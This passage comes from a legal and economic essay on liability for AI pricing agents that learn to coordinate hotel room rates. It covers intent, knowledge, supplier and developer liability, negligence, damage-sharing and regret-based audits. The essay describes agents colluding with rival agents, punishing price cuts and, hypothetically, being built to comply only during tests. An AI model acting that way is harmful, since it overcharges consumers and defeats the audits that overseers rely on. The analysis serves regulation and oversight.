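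Even then, the purpose would be the supplier's. Boonen wrote his software for the firm that profited from the trades, whereas the hotels bought theirs from a supplier. An engineer's hope that prices would stay high is not evidence of Manager A's state of mind unless someone told A about it.

### The agent

A language model may leave a written plan. Suppose agent A's notes for 7 March read, "Hold 130. Undercutting would start a price war." If a manager had written this, a court would accept it as good evidence of why the hotel did not cut its price.

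For the agent, the court would first have to ask whether the sentence influenced the price. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, such sentences were rare and had a small effect on prices. A lawyer who searches thousands of notes will probably find a suspicious one.

An expert could rerun the agent many times on the data for 7 March, with and without the sentence. If the agent charges 130 either way, the sentence did not keep the price up. If it usually drops to 100 without the sentence, the sentence helped keep the price up that night. The expert would need the exact version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Even a positive result would not settle whether the agent has purposes in the way a person does.

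Courts may not have to decide whose state of mind counts. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction that uses three observable features of an AI system in place of a state of mind. They would use these features to trace fault to developers, deployers and users, without making the AI a legal person. The first two columns of this table summarise the proposal, and the third applies it to the hotels.

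| Feature of the system | What it stands in for | The hotels' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | They maximise profit |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | They estimate the profit that will follow from each price |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | They have no limits on coordinating with rivals |

The first feature does not help the guest much, because every hotel is allowed to pursue profit. The second shows that the agent expects a price cut to be costly, but not that any person foresaw this. The third is the most useful, since somebody decided to release or run the agents without safeguards. But a court that relies on the missing safeguards is judging how careful people were, which is a question of negligence. Mukherjee and Chang intend their method to cover algorithmic price-fixing, but it seems better at finding carelessness than intent when separate agents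 coordinate by themselves.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who answers for what it does, writing that attribution "can operate without status" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Jones Walker).

Companies are a precedent for this. Courts hold companies vicariously liable for their employees and can also treat the intentions of senior officers as the company's own, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. An agent that sets every room rate does a revenue manager's work, so it would be odd to count the manager's plan against the hotel but not the same plan from the agent. In a 2018 patent case, the British judge Lord Briggs was confident that courts used to identifying the governing mind of a company could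 do the same for robots. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) noted that the issue had not yet arisen in the UK courts.

Contract law already does this in part. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The trades in *Quoine* were also binding although nobody had seen them. If the hotels' agents exchanged messages fixing a minimum rate, a guest could argue that their agreement binds the hotels too. The hotels would answer that they had set up their agents to sell rooms to guests, not to make deals with each other. But an employer can be liable for price-fixing by an employee it never authorised to fix prices, which weakens that answer.

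Without such messages, attribution does little to help the guest, because the only purpose it assigns to each hotel is the lawful one of holding its own price at 130 while the other does the same.

### Judging conduct instead

Yavar Bathaee argued in 2018 that tests of intent and causation fail when AI systems are opaque. As Mukherjee and Chang summarise his article, the opacity makes it hard to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm or that a particular act caused it. Courts often infer intent from the results a person must have expected, and they often limit responsibility to foreseeable harm. If the developer cannot predict what an agent will learn, a court cannot easily infer intent or find that the harm was foreseeable.

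For pricing agents, this argument is stronger for intent than for causation. An expert could force a price cut to help show that the agents kept the price at 130, even without understanding their internal workings. But the expert would learn this only afterwards, so it isn't evidence of what the managers knew while the agents were running.

Ayres and Balkin think today's AI does not have intentions as humans do, so instead of looking for an agent's actual intentions, they propose two methods that the law already uses for people and companies. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to apply an objective standard of conduct. Where a human would be liable only if they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the AI would have to act reasonably.

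Their main argument is that tests of actual intention exist to protect human freedom. For example, in online threat cases the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the effect of the words, partly because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program has no such freedom and cannot be afraid. They add that using an AI agent instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

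However, both methods supply only a state of mind, and the guest's claim also lacks an unlawful act. If a court presumed that agent A intended the price of 130, the intended act would still be lawful. The rule against lower duties doesn't help either, because a human manager would owe the guest nothing for tacit collusion. Ayres and Balkin's examples are defamation and copyright, where the law already treats the false statement or the copying as a harm. A legislature would first have to create a duty for the hotels, perhaps to take reasonable steps to stop an agent from learning to punish price cuts.

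Another objection is that Manager A, unlike a program, can fear the law. If A might be liable for whatever an agent learns, A may give up software that harmlessly fills empty rooms. Ayres and Balkin's approach partly answers this, because a reasonableness standard protects a careful firm. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbour for AI companies that take reasonable steps against copying. They also cite a 2023 US Senate bill on financial AI, which would have removed the need to prove intent for securities violations but exempted anyone who took reasonable steps to prevent them.

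That protection helps firms only if they can tell what counts as reasonable. A copyright filter can compare a program's output with a protected text, but a filter on room rates could not detect coordination from the price alone, since a rate of 130 might also result from a busy weekend.

### What the managers know, and when

A manager who knew nothing in January may learn a great deal by June. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten pairs of agents like the hotels' coordinates, and that rates always rise to 130 when they do. Rates also rise to 130 in a fifth of the other pairs, for ordinary reasons such as stronger demand. Among 100 pairs, rates would then rise in 10 that coordinate and 18 that do not. After an unexplained rise, the chance of coordination is therefore 10 in 28, or about 36 per cent, up from 10 per cent before it.

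A's supplier then has the agent cut its price for one night and watches how B's agent responds. Suppose the response looks like punishment in 90 per cent of pairs that coordinate and 10 per cent of pairs that do not. A positive result raises the chance that the two agents are coordinating to 83 per cent, and a second, independent positive result raises it to 98 per cent.

| What has happened | Chance that the agents are coordinating |
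|---|---|
| Manager A starts the agent | 10% |
| Rates rise to 130 without explanation | 36% |
| The supplier warns A after one positive test | 83% |
| A second test is also positive | 98% |

At the start, A knows at most that coordination is possible, just as Boonen knew that an error was possible. Ignoring that possibility might be careless, but A does not intend a result that will probably never happen.

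A manager who doesn't ask about the unexplained rise might be wilfully blind, which means shutting one's eyes to the obvious. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats a wilfully blind person as someone who actually knows. But failing to ask counts as knowledge only if the person had a "real reason" to suspect something, according to an earlier case that the Singapore International Commercial Court quoted. A 36 per cent chance might be a good reason to call the supplier, but a manager who assumes that demand has risen is not ignoring the obvious.

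After the warning, A will find it much harder to claim ignorance. If A tells the supplier to stop testing and put nothing more in writing, a court could reasonably treat A as knowing what the tests would have shown. A need not be certain. In the *Gypsum* case, the U.S. Supreme Court referred to knowledge of an action's "probable consequences", and 83 per cent is probable in the ordinary sense of the word.

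Leaving the agent on after the second test looks like an intention to keep the price high. Under the American tort rule that Ayres and Balkin quote, someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having wanted it.

Continued use matters more for the hotels than it did for B2C2 because the hotels make new contracts every night. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major database breakdown" the morning after the trades, but the contracts already existed, so what he knew that morning did not count. Suppose the hotels' price reaches 130 on 1 January and both managers receive a second positive test after 60 nights. Guests have overpaid 306,000 by then. If the managers know the result and still leave the agents running, guests overpay another 1,555,500 by the end of the year.

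Continued use can therefore establish the missing intention, at least from the date of the warning, but not the missing agreement. In Europe, it might show that the managers acted "knowingly", but it would not establish the missing contact. Knowledge could decide the case if the other elements were already present. This might happen if Manager A refused to ask whether a shared supplier pools the hotels' private data, or refused to read a log after hearing that the agents had been exchanging messages. Even then, an American court would also need evidence about Manager B, because A cannot make an agreement alone.

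Witnesses might also prove what a manager knew. An engineer who had warned Manager A could describe the warning in court. Glad pointed out that pricing software leaves logs and that many more people, including engineers and account managers, know about it than about a traditional cartel. In January 2026 his division announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online used-car auctions.

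A standard based on knowledge, however, gives firms a reason not to learn too much. If A never asks the supplier to test the agent, A may never have a real reason for suspicion, and so may never be wilfully blind. A more careful manager who orders the test and then leaves the agent on could be in a worse legal position. An objective standard would remove the advantage of not testing, because a court could ask why A had not ordered a test.

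## Who should answer: the deployer, the supplier or the model developer?

Even under an objective standard, a court has to decide whose conduct to judge. The two hotels, their two suppliers and the two model developers may all have contributed to the price of 130. If a court or legislature decides that the guests should get back their 5,100 a night, each of the six firms can point to another that seems more to blame. Most existing rules that make one party liable for another's conduct also require that somebody has committed a wrong, which the guests cannot yet show.

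### Comparing the candidates

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this difficulty the "many hands problem", an established term. He argues that if liability depended mainly on blame, the people who design and run an agent could use its autonomy as an excuse. He quotes another scholar's warning that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

Kolt would look instead at how well each firm could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put the harm right. On prevention, a court would consider whether the firm had information such as safety test results and could change the agent's design or operation. The table compares the candidates on Kolt's two criteria and on three others that relate more closely to blame.

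| | Deployer | Supplier | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Sets the goal and can switch the agent off | Designs, trains and updates the agent | Shapes the model's general behaviour |
| Foresight | Knows the local market, but rarely how the agent works | Can test the agent and compare many customers | Knows the model, but often not who uses it to set prices |
| Benefit | 1,650 a night | A fee, which may not depend on room rates | Payment for use of the model |
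| Ability to prevent | Can change the goal or the supplier | Can test and retrain the agent | Can train the model not to collude, but only in general |
| Ability to pay | Often limited | Varies | Often the greatest |

The hotels benefit most from the higher price. A supplier on a flat fee gains nothing from it, while one that takes 1 per cent of room revenue earns 110.50 a night from each hotel instead of 100. The model developer charges for use, so it earns the same whatever room rate the agent chooses.

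The supplier is usually best placed to prevent the harm before selling the agent. Legal economists call the party that can avoid a loss most cheaply the least-cost avoider. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes this as a reason for making AI providers liable, because users may be unable to spot or correct a fault in an agent. If a proper test in a simulated market costs 50,000, a supplier with 200 hotel customers can run it once for 250 per hotel, whereas the hotels would spend 10 million between them if each paid for its own test.

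But testing an agent against copies of itself does not show how it will behave against a rival's agent, which the supplier may be unable to obtain. Nobody can observe that behaviour until Hotel A starts using the agent. The supplier can still run tests then, but the hotel decides whether to leave the agent on.

The model developer influences prices even though it is far removed from the hotels. In Lee's experiment, prices depended heavily on which language model the sellers used. However, Fish and colleagues found that a few lines of instructions also changed prices, and the supplier or the hotel writes those instructions. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot test it in every market.

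One reason not to base liability on ability to pay alone is that this would often make the model developer liable too. A developer that had to pay damages over room rates it neither set nor profited from would probably charge all its customers more, or forbid them to use the model for pricing. It seems better to hold liable the firm best placed to prevent the harm, and to consider other firms' resources if that firm cannot pay.

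Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places ultimate responsibility on the agent's owner. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. He allows that evidence of negligence might shift some of the responsibility. His principle works well for an absurd price, which any manager can reject. But a rate of 130 looks normal, so A would have little reason to refuse it without information that the supplier is more likely to have.

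### Employee, contractor or tool

If vicarious liability applied to Hotel A's agent as it does to an employee, the guests would not have to prove anything about the manager. But American law defines an agent as someone who consents to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Kolt takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law. Gabison and Xian argue that current language models cannot enter such a relationship, because both sides must agree to it. Vicarious liability also requires the agent to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach.

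Courts could still apply the rule by analogy, but they would have to decide whether the software is more like an employee or an independent contractor, because clients are not normally vicariously liable for contractors. Gabison and Xian explain that courts look at the contract and how much control the client has. An agent that works out its own pricing strategy seems closer to a contractor, so hotels might become less liable as their agents became more capable.

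European competition law avoids part of this problem because it treats a business as a single unit that includes its employees. An authority can fine a company for what an authorised employee did, even if the company's managers didn't know about it. Knapp (2018), in *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct of a Third Party under EU Competition Law*, traces this rule to a 1983 judgment, *Musique Diffusion française*. The European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to such an employee, which makes it fairly easy to attribute the agent's conduct to Hotel A. An outside supplier is a separate business, so a different rule applies.

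The Court of Justice set out that rule in *VM Remonts*, a 2016 judgment about bids for a public contract in Latvia. One of three bidders had hired a law firm to prepare its bid. The law firm passed the work to a consultancy, which colluded with the other two bidders. Latvia's competition authority fined all three, but a regional court annulled the finding against the bidder that had hired the law firm. On appeal, Latvia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice when a firm is liable for an independent contractor. The answer was that any one of these conditions is enough:

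- The contractor was in fact acting under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen their anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The court's independent adviser, Advocate General Wathelet, had proposed a stricter rule (*Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet*, 2015). Knapp reports that Wathelet would have presumed the firm liable unless it produced enough evidence to the contrary. The court instead left the burden of proof with the authority.

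If Hotel A's supplier runs the agent as a service, the supplier is A's contractor. A controls the supplier only loosely, by setting a goal. After two positive tests, A knows that the agents are coordinating, but neither Hotel B nor A's supplier necessarily had an anti-competitive aim. The condition about foreseeable risk fits best. A manager who has heard that one in ten such pairs of agents coordinates, and who starts the agent without asking about tests, has arguably accepted the risk.

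Knapp criticises this condition because it is unclear what counts as foreseeable, and because firms often lack the staff to watch all their contractors and subcontractors. The guests have a bigger problem, which is that there may be no infringement to attribute to anyone. In the passage that the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes, the court was deciding when a firm is liable "for a concerted practice" because of its contractor's acts. The Latvian consultancy had coordinated rival bids, whereas A's supplier has coordinated with nobody. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) reads the Commission's guidelines as saying that a firm may, in principle, lawfully use a pricing tool based on public data if it does so independently.

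Hotel A's liability may also depend on whether it or the supplier runs the agent. If A installs the agent on its own computers, the Commission's comparison to an employee applies and A answers for it directly. If the supplier runs the agent and only sends rates to A's booking system, A can argue that it hired an independent contractor and that an authority must therefore prove one of the three conditions. A hotel that handed over more of its pricing could then have a better defence, which is the kind of incentive Kolt warns about.

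### Suppliers and developers as cartel helpers

An authority can also pursue the supplier or developer. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice held a consultancy liable for a cartel among producers, although the consultancy did not compete in their market. It had organised the producers' meetings, helped settle disputes and shared confidential market data, and it knew the cartel's purpose.

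DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) applies this principle to model developers. A developer could be liable if it knew, or should have known, that competitors were using its model to coordinate prices. The firm lists possible signs of awareness, such as advertising the tool as a way to raise prices across a market, ignoring complaints, or recording the risk in internal documents but not acting on it. A clause in the user's contract would not generally protect the developer.

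The developers in the hotels' case would probably not be liable as things stand. DLA Piper notes that a language model in its standard form does not pass one user's information to another in real time, so two hotels using the same model would not be pooling data in the way the Atlantic City hotels allegedly did. But a developer's awareness of the risk may become easier to prove. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should document. A developer that records this tendency and then promotes the model for pricing without safeguards has created evidence that it was aware of the risk.

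Suppliers face the greatest risk when customers share data. Financier Worldwide's *Algorithmic collusion* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a supplier may be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that customers would use its tool to exchange sensitive pricing information unlawfully. Mexico's competition authority is considering a broader approach. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it asserted in May 2026 that software providers may be liable for failing to prevent collusion, even without proof of intent. This approach could matter for separately run agents, but only if "collusion" includes coordination that no person agreed to.

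### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim does not require a shared purpose. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The barristers McCormick and White (2026), writing about the Moltbook thread in *The robots are coming*, suggest that claimants might sue over a failure to install guardrails against collusion.

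A court can judge whether a firm was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If one in ten pairs of agents coordinates, the expected overcharge for a pair of hotels is a tenth of 1,861,500 a year, or about 186,000. A test that detects nine out of ten coordinating pairs could prevent about 168,000 of this, so even a hotel that had to pay the full 50,000 should buy it. If only one pair in 1,000 coordinates, the test could be expected to prevent less than 1,700 a year. A hotel could then reasonably refuse to spend 50,000, but a supplier that could test for 250 per customer would still look careless if it didn't. The true rate of coordination is unknown, so a court would have to rely on expert estimates.

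McCormick and White consider foreseeability a key issue, because nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do. Kolt doubts that requiring it is appropriate for such unpredictable agents. Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle in pricing cases than they suggest. Claimants normally have to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not every step that led to it, and economists have published simulations of colluding agents for years. It would be hard for a supplier of pricing software to claim it was unaware of this research, though a family that runs one hotel might be able to.

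The standard of care is also hard to set. Under agency law, agents with special skills are held to a higher standard, and Kolt observes that a similar rule for AI would hold specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones doing the same work. He worries that large developers would then avoid making specialised agents and leave the market to firms with fewer resources for safety. A supplier might also claim the lower standard by selling hotels a general model with a page of pricing instructions.

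The main obstacle for the guests is that they have lost only money, and American and British courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. A hotel has no general duty to keep its rates low, though it must take care that its stairs are safe.

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a firm had taken enough care, and a firm would gain nothing by avoiding tests. Gabison and Xian note that many scholars favour it for AI providers because AI systems are hard for outsiders to examine. Providers object that they cannot predict how customers will use an agent, so they cannot estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that firms divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable. For example, A's supplier might promise to reimburse A if an untested update leads to a claim. Such a contract would not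 bind the guests, because they did not sign it.

A rule of strict liability also needs a clear trigger. It is easy to tell that a boiler has exploded, but harder to tell that two agents are coordinating. If a price rise alone triggered liability, all 28 pairs whose rates rose in the earlier example would have to pay, including the 18 that had competed normally.

### Is a colluding agent a defective product?

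Manufacturers already face strict liability for defective products. In the United States, a claimant can rely on a defect in design or manufacture, or on an inadequate warning. Gabison and Xian explain that courts may judge a design by considering the alternatives, which reintroduces the question of care. The guests could argue that A's agent should have had a safeguard against punishing price cuts. But American product liability rules also generally exclude purely financial losses.

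The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, and DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the directive's recitals treat AI system developers as manufacturers.

However, the directive does not cover overcharges. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, people can claim only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A guest who pays 130 for a room worth 100 has lost money but has not been in danger.

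The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the revised product rules, would have made some negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have done little for the guests anyway, because they would still have had to show that somebody breached a duty meant to protect them from overcharges.

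### Who caused the overcharge?

Even if the guests find a rule that applies, they must prove causation. Under the "but for" test, a court considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

If only A's agent charges 130, A fills just 30 rooms and earns 2,700, while B fills 150. A's guests overpay by 900, but A earns 3,300 a night less than it would if both hotels charged 100. A's agent will soon cut the price, so the harm does not last. The same is true if only B's agent charges 130. If both agents charge 130, guests lose 5,100 a night for as long as the price stays there.

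There would be no lasting overcharge without A's agent, so A caused the whole 5,100. By the same reasoning, so did B. Both conclusions are correct, but together they come to 10,200, twice what the guests lost. The test shows that both hotels are causes, but not how much each should pay.

It is harder to apply to a supplier, because Hotel A would probably have bought another agent instead. If one pair in ten coordinates, that agent would probably have competed, so the guests can say that this supplier's agent made the difference. If nine pairs in ten coordinate, that agent would probably have kept the price at 130 too, and the supplier can argue that the guests would have overpaid anyway. The case against any one supplier therefore weakens as coordination becomes more common.

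With more hotels, the test can fail completely. If there are three, and any two of their agents can keep prices high without the third, removing one agent makes no difference. None of them is then a "but for" cause, although together they caused the harm. Courts sometimes avoid this result by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

### Dividing the bill

Under joint and several liability, the guests can recover the whole 5,100 from either hotel. They do not have to work out what each agent contributed, and they still receive full payment if one hotel is bankrupt. The EU's 2014 directive on competition damages lets the hotel that pays recover a contribution from the other, based on each firm's relative responsibility. In the United States, the Supreme Court refused to create such a right for antitrust defendants in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials*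 (1981). Successful antitrust claimants there also receive three times their loss, so if the hotels had broken the Sherman Act, A might have to pay 15,300 for each night and recover nothing from B.

The simplest way to share the cost is to divide it equally, at 2,550 each. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives the same result. It averages the harm each agent adds over the two orders in which the agents could start charging 130. The first agent to start adds no lasting harm and the second adds 5,100, so each hotel pays 2,550. Including the 900 that guests overpay when one agent charges 130 alone doesn't change the result, because the first agent then adds 900 and the second 4,200.

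The Shapley value also works when the "but for" test fails. If any two of three agents can keep the price up, the second to start adds all the harm. Each hotel's agent is second in a third of the possible orders, so each hotel pays for a third of the harm. A hotel whose agent never adds any harm pays nothing.

Including suppliers and developers can distort the shares. Suppose Hotel A built its own agent, Hotel B used a supplier and a model developer, and the harm required all four firms. Each firm's Shapley value would be 1,275, so B's side would pay 3,825, three times as much as A, only because more firms worked on its agent. A court can avoid this by first dividing the total between the two hotels' sides and then dividing each side's share among its firms.

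Another possibility is to divide the bill in proportion to each hotel's gain. When both charge 130, each gains 1,650, so each still pays 2,550. The results differ if A's agent holds its price at 130 while B's charges 120. A then fills 70 rooms and B fills 105. A earns 6,300, which is 300 more than under competition, and B earns 8,400, which is 2,400 more. The guests at each hotel overpay by 2,100, or 4,200 in total.

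| | A, the price leader | B, the undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly gain | 300 | 2,400 |
| Payment under equal division | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Result after paying, compared with competition | −1,800 | +300 |
| Payment in proportion to gain | 467 | 3,733 |
| Result after paying, compared with competition | −167 | −1,333 |

The Shapley value again gives equal division, because the high price lasts only if both agents take part. But equal division leaves B 300 a night better off than under competition, so B has no financial reason to stop. Division by gain leaves both hotels worse off than under competition.

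Basing liability on each hotel's gain has its own weakness, because A pays little even though its agent holds the price up, as the Gemini sellers did in Lee's experiment. A price leader that gained nothing would pay nothing, even if the overcharge depended on it. A court would also have to estimate what each hotel would have earned under competition, and the hotels would dispute those estimates.

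Price leaders can sometimes gain a lot. Schwartz (2026) describes a US Federal Trade Commission complaint about Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing tool that allegedly raised prices when it predicted that other retailers would follow. According to the complaint, the tool brought Amazon more than a billion dollars in extra profit. A fixed rule that leaders should pay less than followers, or more, would therefore be unwise. For the two hotels, it would probably be fairest to make both jointly and severally liable to the guests, then divide the cost according to how much each gained, with an adjustment if one manager ignored a warning.

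### Deployers who could not have known

The columnist in Mint worries that the law may reach too far. NLIU CBCL's *Addressing Algorithmic Collusion in Indian Competition Law* warns that if liability depends only on effects, firms may face sanctions for conduct that they neither intended nor could reasonably have predicted. The article proposes tying responsibility to foreseeability and design instead. A family hotel can do little more than choose a reputable supplier and get its assurance that it has tested the agent. A rule that required more would favour large chains that employ their own experts.

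A negligence rule protects that hotel but leaves the guests without compensation unless the supplier was careless. Alternatively, the hotel could be required to return its gain even though it was not at fault. Returning 1,650 a night would leave it no worse off than under competition. If it had to pay its half of the overcharge, 2,550, it would lose 900 for every night of a problem it could not have discovered.

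In the 60 nights before the managers learned of the second positive test, the guests overpaid 306,000, while the hotels together gained 198,000. If the hotels returned their gains, the guests would still be 108,000 short. A supplier that had skipped a reasonable test could fairly be required to pay the difference, and the hotels could owe the full overcharge from the date they learned of the result.

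This arrangement still harms a hotel that a court wrongly identifies as coordinating. If strong demand raised its rates, the supposed gain is ordinary profit, and the hotel loses money by returning it. The guests should therefore have to produce evidence about how the agents respond to price cuts, even if they do not have to prove fault.

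## Can there be a rule that needs neither agreement nor intention?

Dividing the damages makes sense only if the hotels owe any, and under present law they probably don't. A legislature could change that by prohibiting something the agents did, so that a guest would not have to prove that anyone agreed to the price of 130 or intended it. Lawyers debated such a rule for human sellers long before pricing software existed. Most rejected it because they could not see what a judge would order the sellers to do.

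### Ordering a firm to ignore its rivals

In 1962, the antitrust scholar Donald Turner objected that any sensible manager in a market with few sellers considers how rivals will respond, so a court that prohibited this would be telling managers to act irrationally. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, agreed in a 1988 opinion that Harrington quotes. He called such pricing undesirable, but wondered how a judge could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

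Suppose a judge gave Manager A that order. A could keep charging 130 and say the town was busy, and nobody could check A's real reason. The judge could instead order A to charge 100, but would then have to set a new rate whenever wages or demand changed, which is a price regulator's job.

Richard Posner answered Turner in 1969. He thought tacit and explicit collusion had much in common, and he favoured using economic evidence against both. Kaplow (2024) observes that later writers cite Posner without engaging much with what he wrote. In 2010, as an appeals court judge, Posner accepted that Section 1 forbids only agreements.

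### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

Harrington argues that software changes the problem because an investigator can examine a pricing agent's strategy, while a manager's is hidden in the manager's head. A judge can therefore forbid Hotel A to run a program with a particular property, rather than having to tell it to ignore Hotel B. Harrington proposes a per se ban on pricing algorithms with properties that support supracompetitive prices. To enforce the ban, experts would read the program's code, or feed it invented market conditions and record the prices it sets.

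In a simple two-price market like the hotels', Harrington would ban any rule that makes a seller's price depend on its rival's past prices. The four-row rule for punishing price cuts would be illegal. A rule that always charged 130 would be legal, because it neither rewards nor punishes anyone. It also would not keep prices high for long if Hotel B's agent learned to undercut it. Harrington adds in a footnote that he does not suggest this ban for real markets, where firms have good reasons to watch their rivals. For example, if Hotel B closes a wing and raises its rates, Hotel A's agent should be free to respond.

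A ban would therefore have to target a narrower property, and Harrington outlines how to find one. Researchers would first run many learning agents in simulated markets and record which ones reached high prices. They would then look for properties shared only by those agents' pricing rules. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties prohibited, to check that high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed the same.

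Harrington would judge a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it covers a colluding algorithm divided by the chance that it covers a competing one. A ban that covers 90 per cent of colluding algorithms and 10 per cent of competing ones has a ratio of 9. If the features that help agents collude also made them efficient, the ratio would be close to 1 and no ban would be worth having. He expects the features to differ. Firms benefit from pricing software because it estimates demand and adjusts quickly to new conditions, and neither task requires influencing a rival's future prices.

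The hotel example shows why the property may still be hard to identify. When B cuts its price to 100, A earns the most that night by matching it, so an agent that considered only that night's profit would respond the same way as one that was punishing B. A's agent behaves more suspiciously when it stays at 130 while B does, although it could earn 1,350 more by charging 100.

Harrington's ban also needs a legal basis. Since Section 1 requires an agreement, he suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". An appeals court limited the use of Section 5 in *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), a case about makers of petrol additives who had separately adopted similar pricing practices. It held that without an agreement, the Commission had to show an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any independent, legitimate business reason for the conduct.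 Manager A had an obvious business reason to buy a pricing agent, but a reason for turning down an extra 1,350 every night is harder to find, other than how A expects B to respond.

### An audit of forgone profit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use that forgone profit to test for collusion. They doubt that inspecting the software would work. Reading code requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Running the program on invented inputs covers only a few of the conditions it will meet, and a supplier could make it comply only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. They would instead require the seller's agent to record data while it runs, and the seller to show from those data that it is not colluding.

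Courts have sometimes put a similar burden on human sellers. *Conscious Parallelism and Price Fixing* describes a "business-justifications test", under which a court may infer an agreement from parallel conduct if the firms cannot show legitimate, independent reasons for it. The audit replaces the firms' explanations with a number called calibrated regret.

To calculate it, an auditor takes all the nights on which the seller charged a particular price and finds the single replacement price that would have earned the most on those nights, given what the rivals charged. The auditor repeats this for every price the seller used, adds up the gains and divides by the total number of nights. In simplified form,

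regret = (1/T) × Σₚ maxᵩ Σ [profit at q − profit at p],

where T is the number of nights, p is a price the seller charged, q is its replacement, and the inner sum covers the nights when the seller charged p.

If both hotels charge 130 every night, A could have earned 9,000 instead of 7,650 by charging 100, so its regret is 1,350 a night. This figure doesn't shrink however long the agents run. If both charge 100, switching to 130 would cost A 3,300 a night. A does best by keeping its price, so its regret is zero.

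The calculation deliberately holds B's price at 130, although B's agent would respond to a price cut. If a seller has low regret, its price makes sense even without the prospect of retaliation. Requiring sellers to price this way is close to what Breyer thought no court could order. The auditor doesn't have to know why the price is high, so neither agreement nor intention matters.

Best-in-hindsight regret, the simpler measure based on one fixed price for all nights, can miss high prices when demand varies. Suppose a different hotel has as many quiet nights as busy ones, and would earn these profits given its rivals' prices:

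| | 100 | 130 | 160 | 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet night** | 6,000 | 5,400 | 2,400 | 750 |
| **Busy night** | 9,000 | 11,700 | 13,200 | 12,900 |

The hotel charges 130 on quiet nights and 190 on busy ones, both one step too high, and earns an average of 9,150 a night. The best fixed price, 130, would earn 8,550, so the hotel has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would gain 600 per quiet night by charging 100 instead of 130, and 300 per busy night by charging 160 instead of 190. Its calibrated regret is the average of these gains, 450 a night.

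Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the simpler measure can fail even when demand never varies. In their example, one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm, which mostly charges whichever price would have earned the most so far. The other seller steers it into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Both earn more than they could under competition, yet both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero.

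### What the auditor has to know

An auditor can see what Hotel A sold at 130, but not what it would have sold at 100. The 2024 version of the audit solves this by requiring an agent to charge every possible price at random at least occasionally. For each round, the auditor needs the price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the agent chose each price. If A charges 100 on 5 per cent of nights, the auditor counts each of those nights twenty times to estimate what A would have earned by charging 100 throughout.

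Sellers may have good reasons never to charge certain prices, so the 2025 version drops the requirement. If A never tries a price, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. Suppose the town has 200 potential guests and A has only ever charged 130. The auditor must allow that all 200 might come to A at 100, which would bring in 12,000, and therefore puts A's regret at 4,350.

This also catches a hotel that competes. If A has only ever charged 100 and fills 100 rooms, the auditor must assume that it would fill 100 rooms at 130 too, which puts A's regret at 3,000. A can show that its regret is actually zero by charging 130 now and then. Each trial costs it 3,300, so one trial every fifty nights costs 66 a night, or about 24,000 a year.

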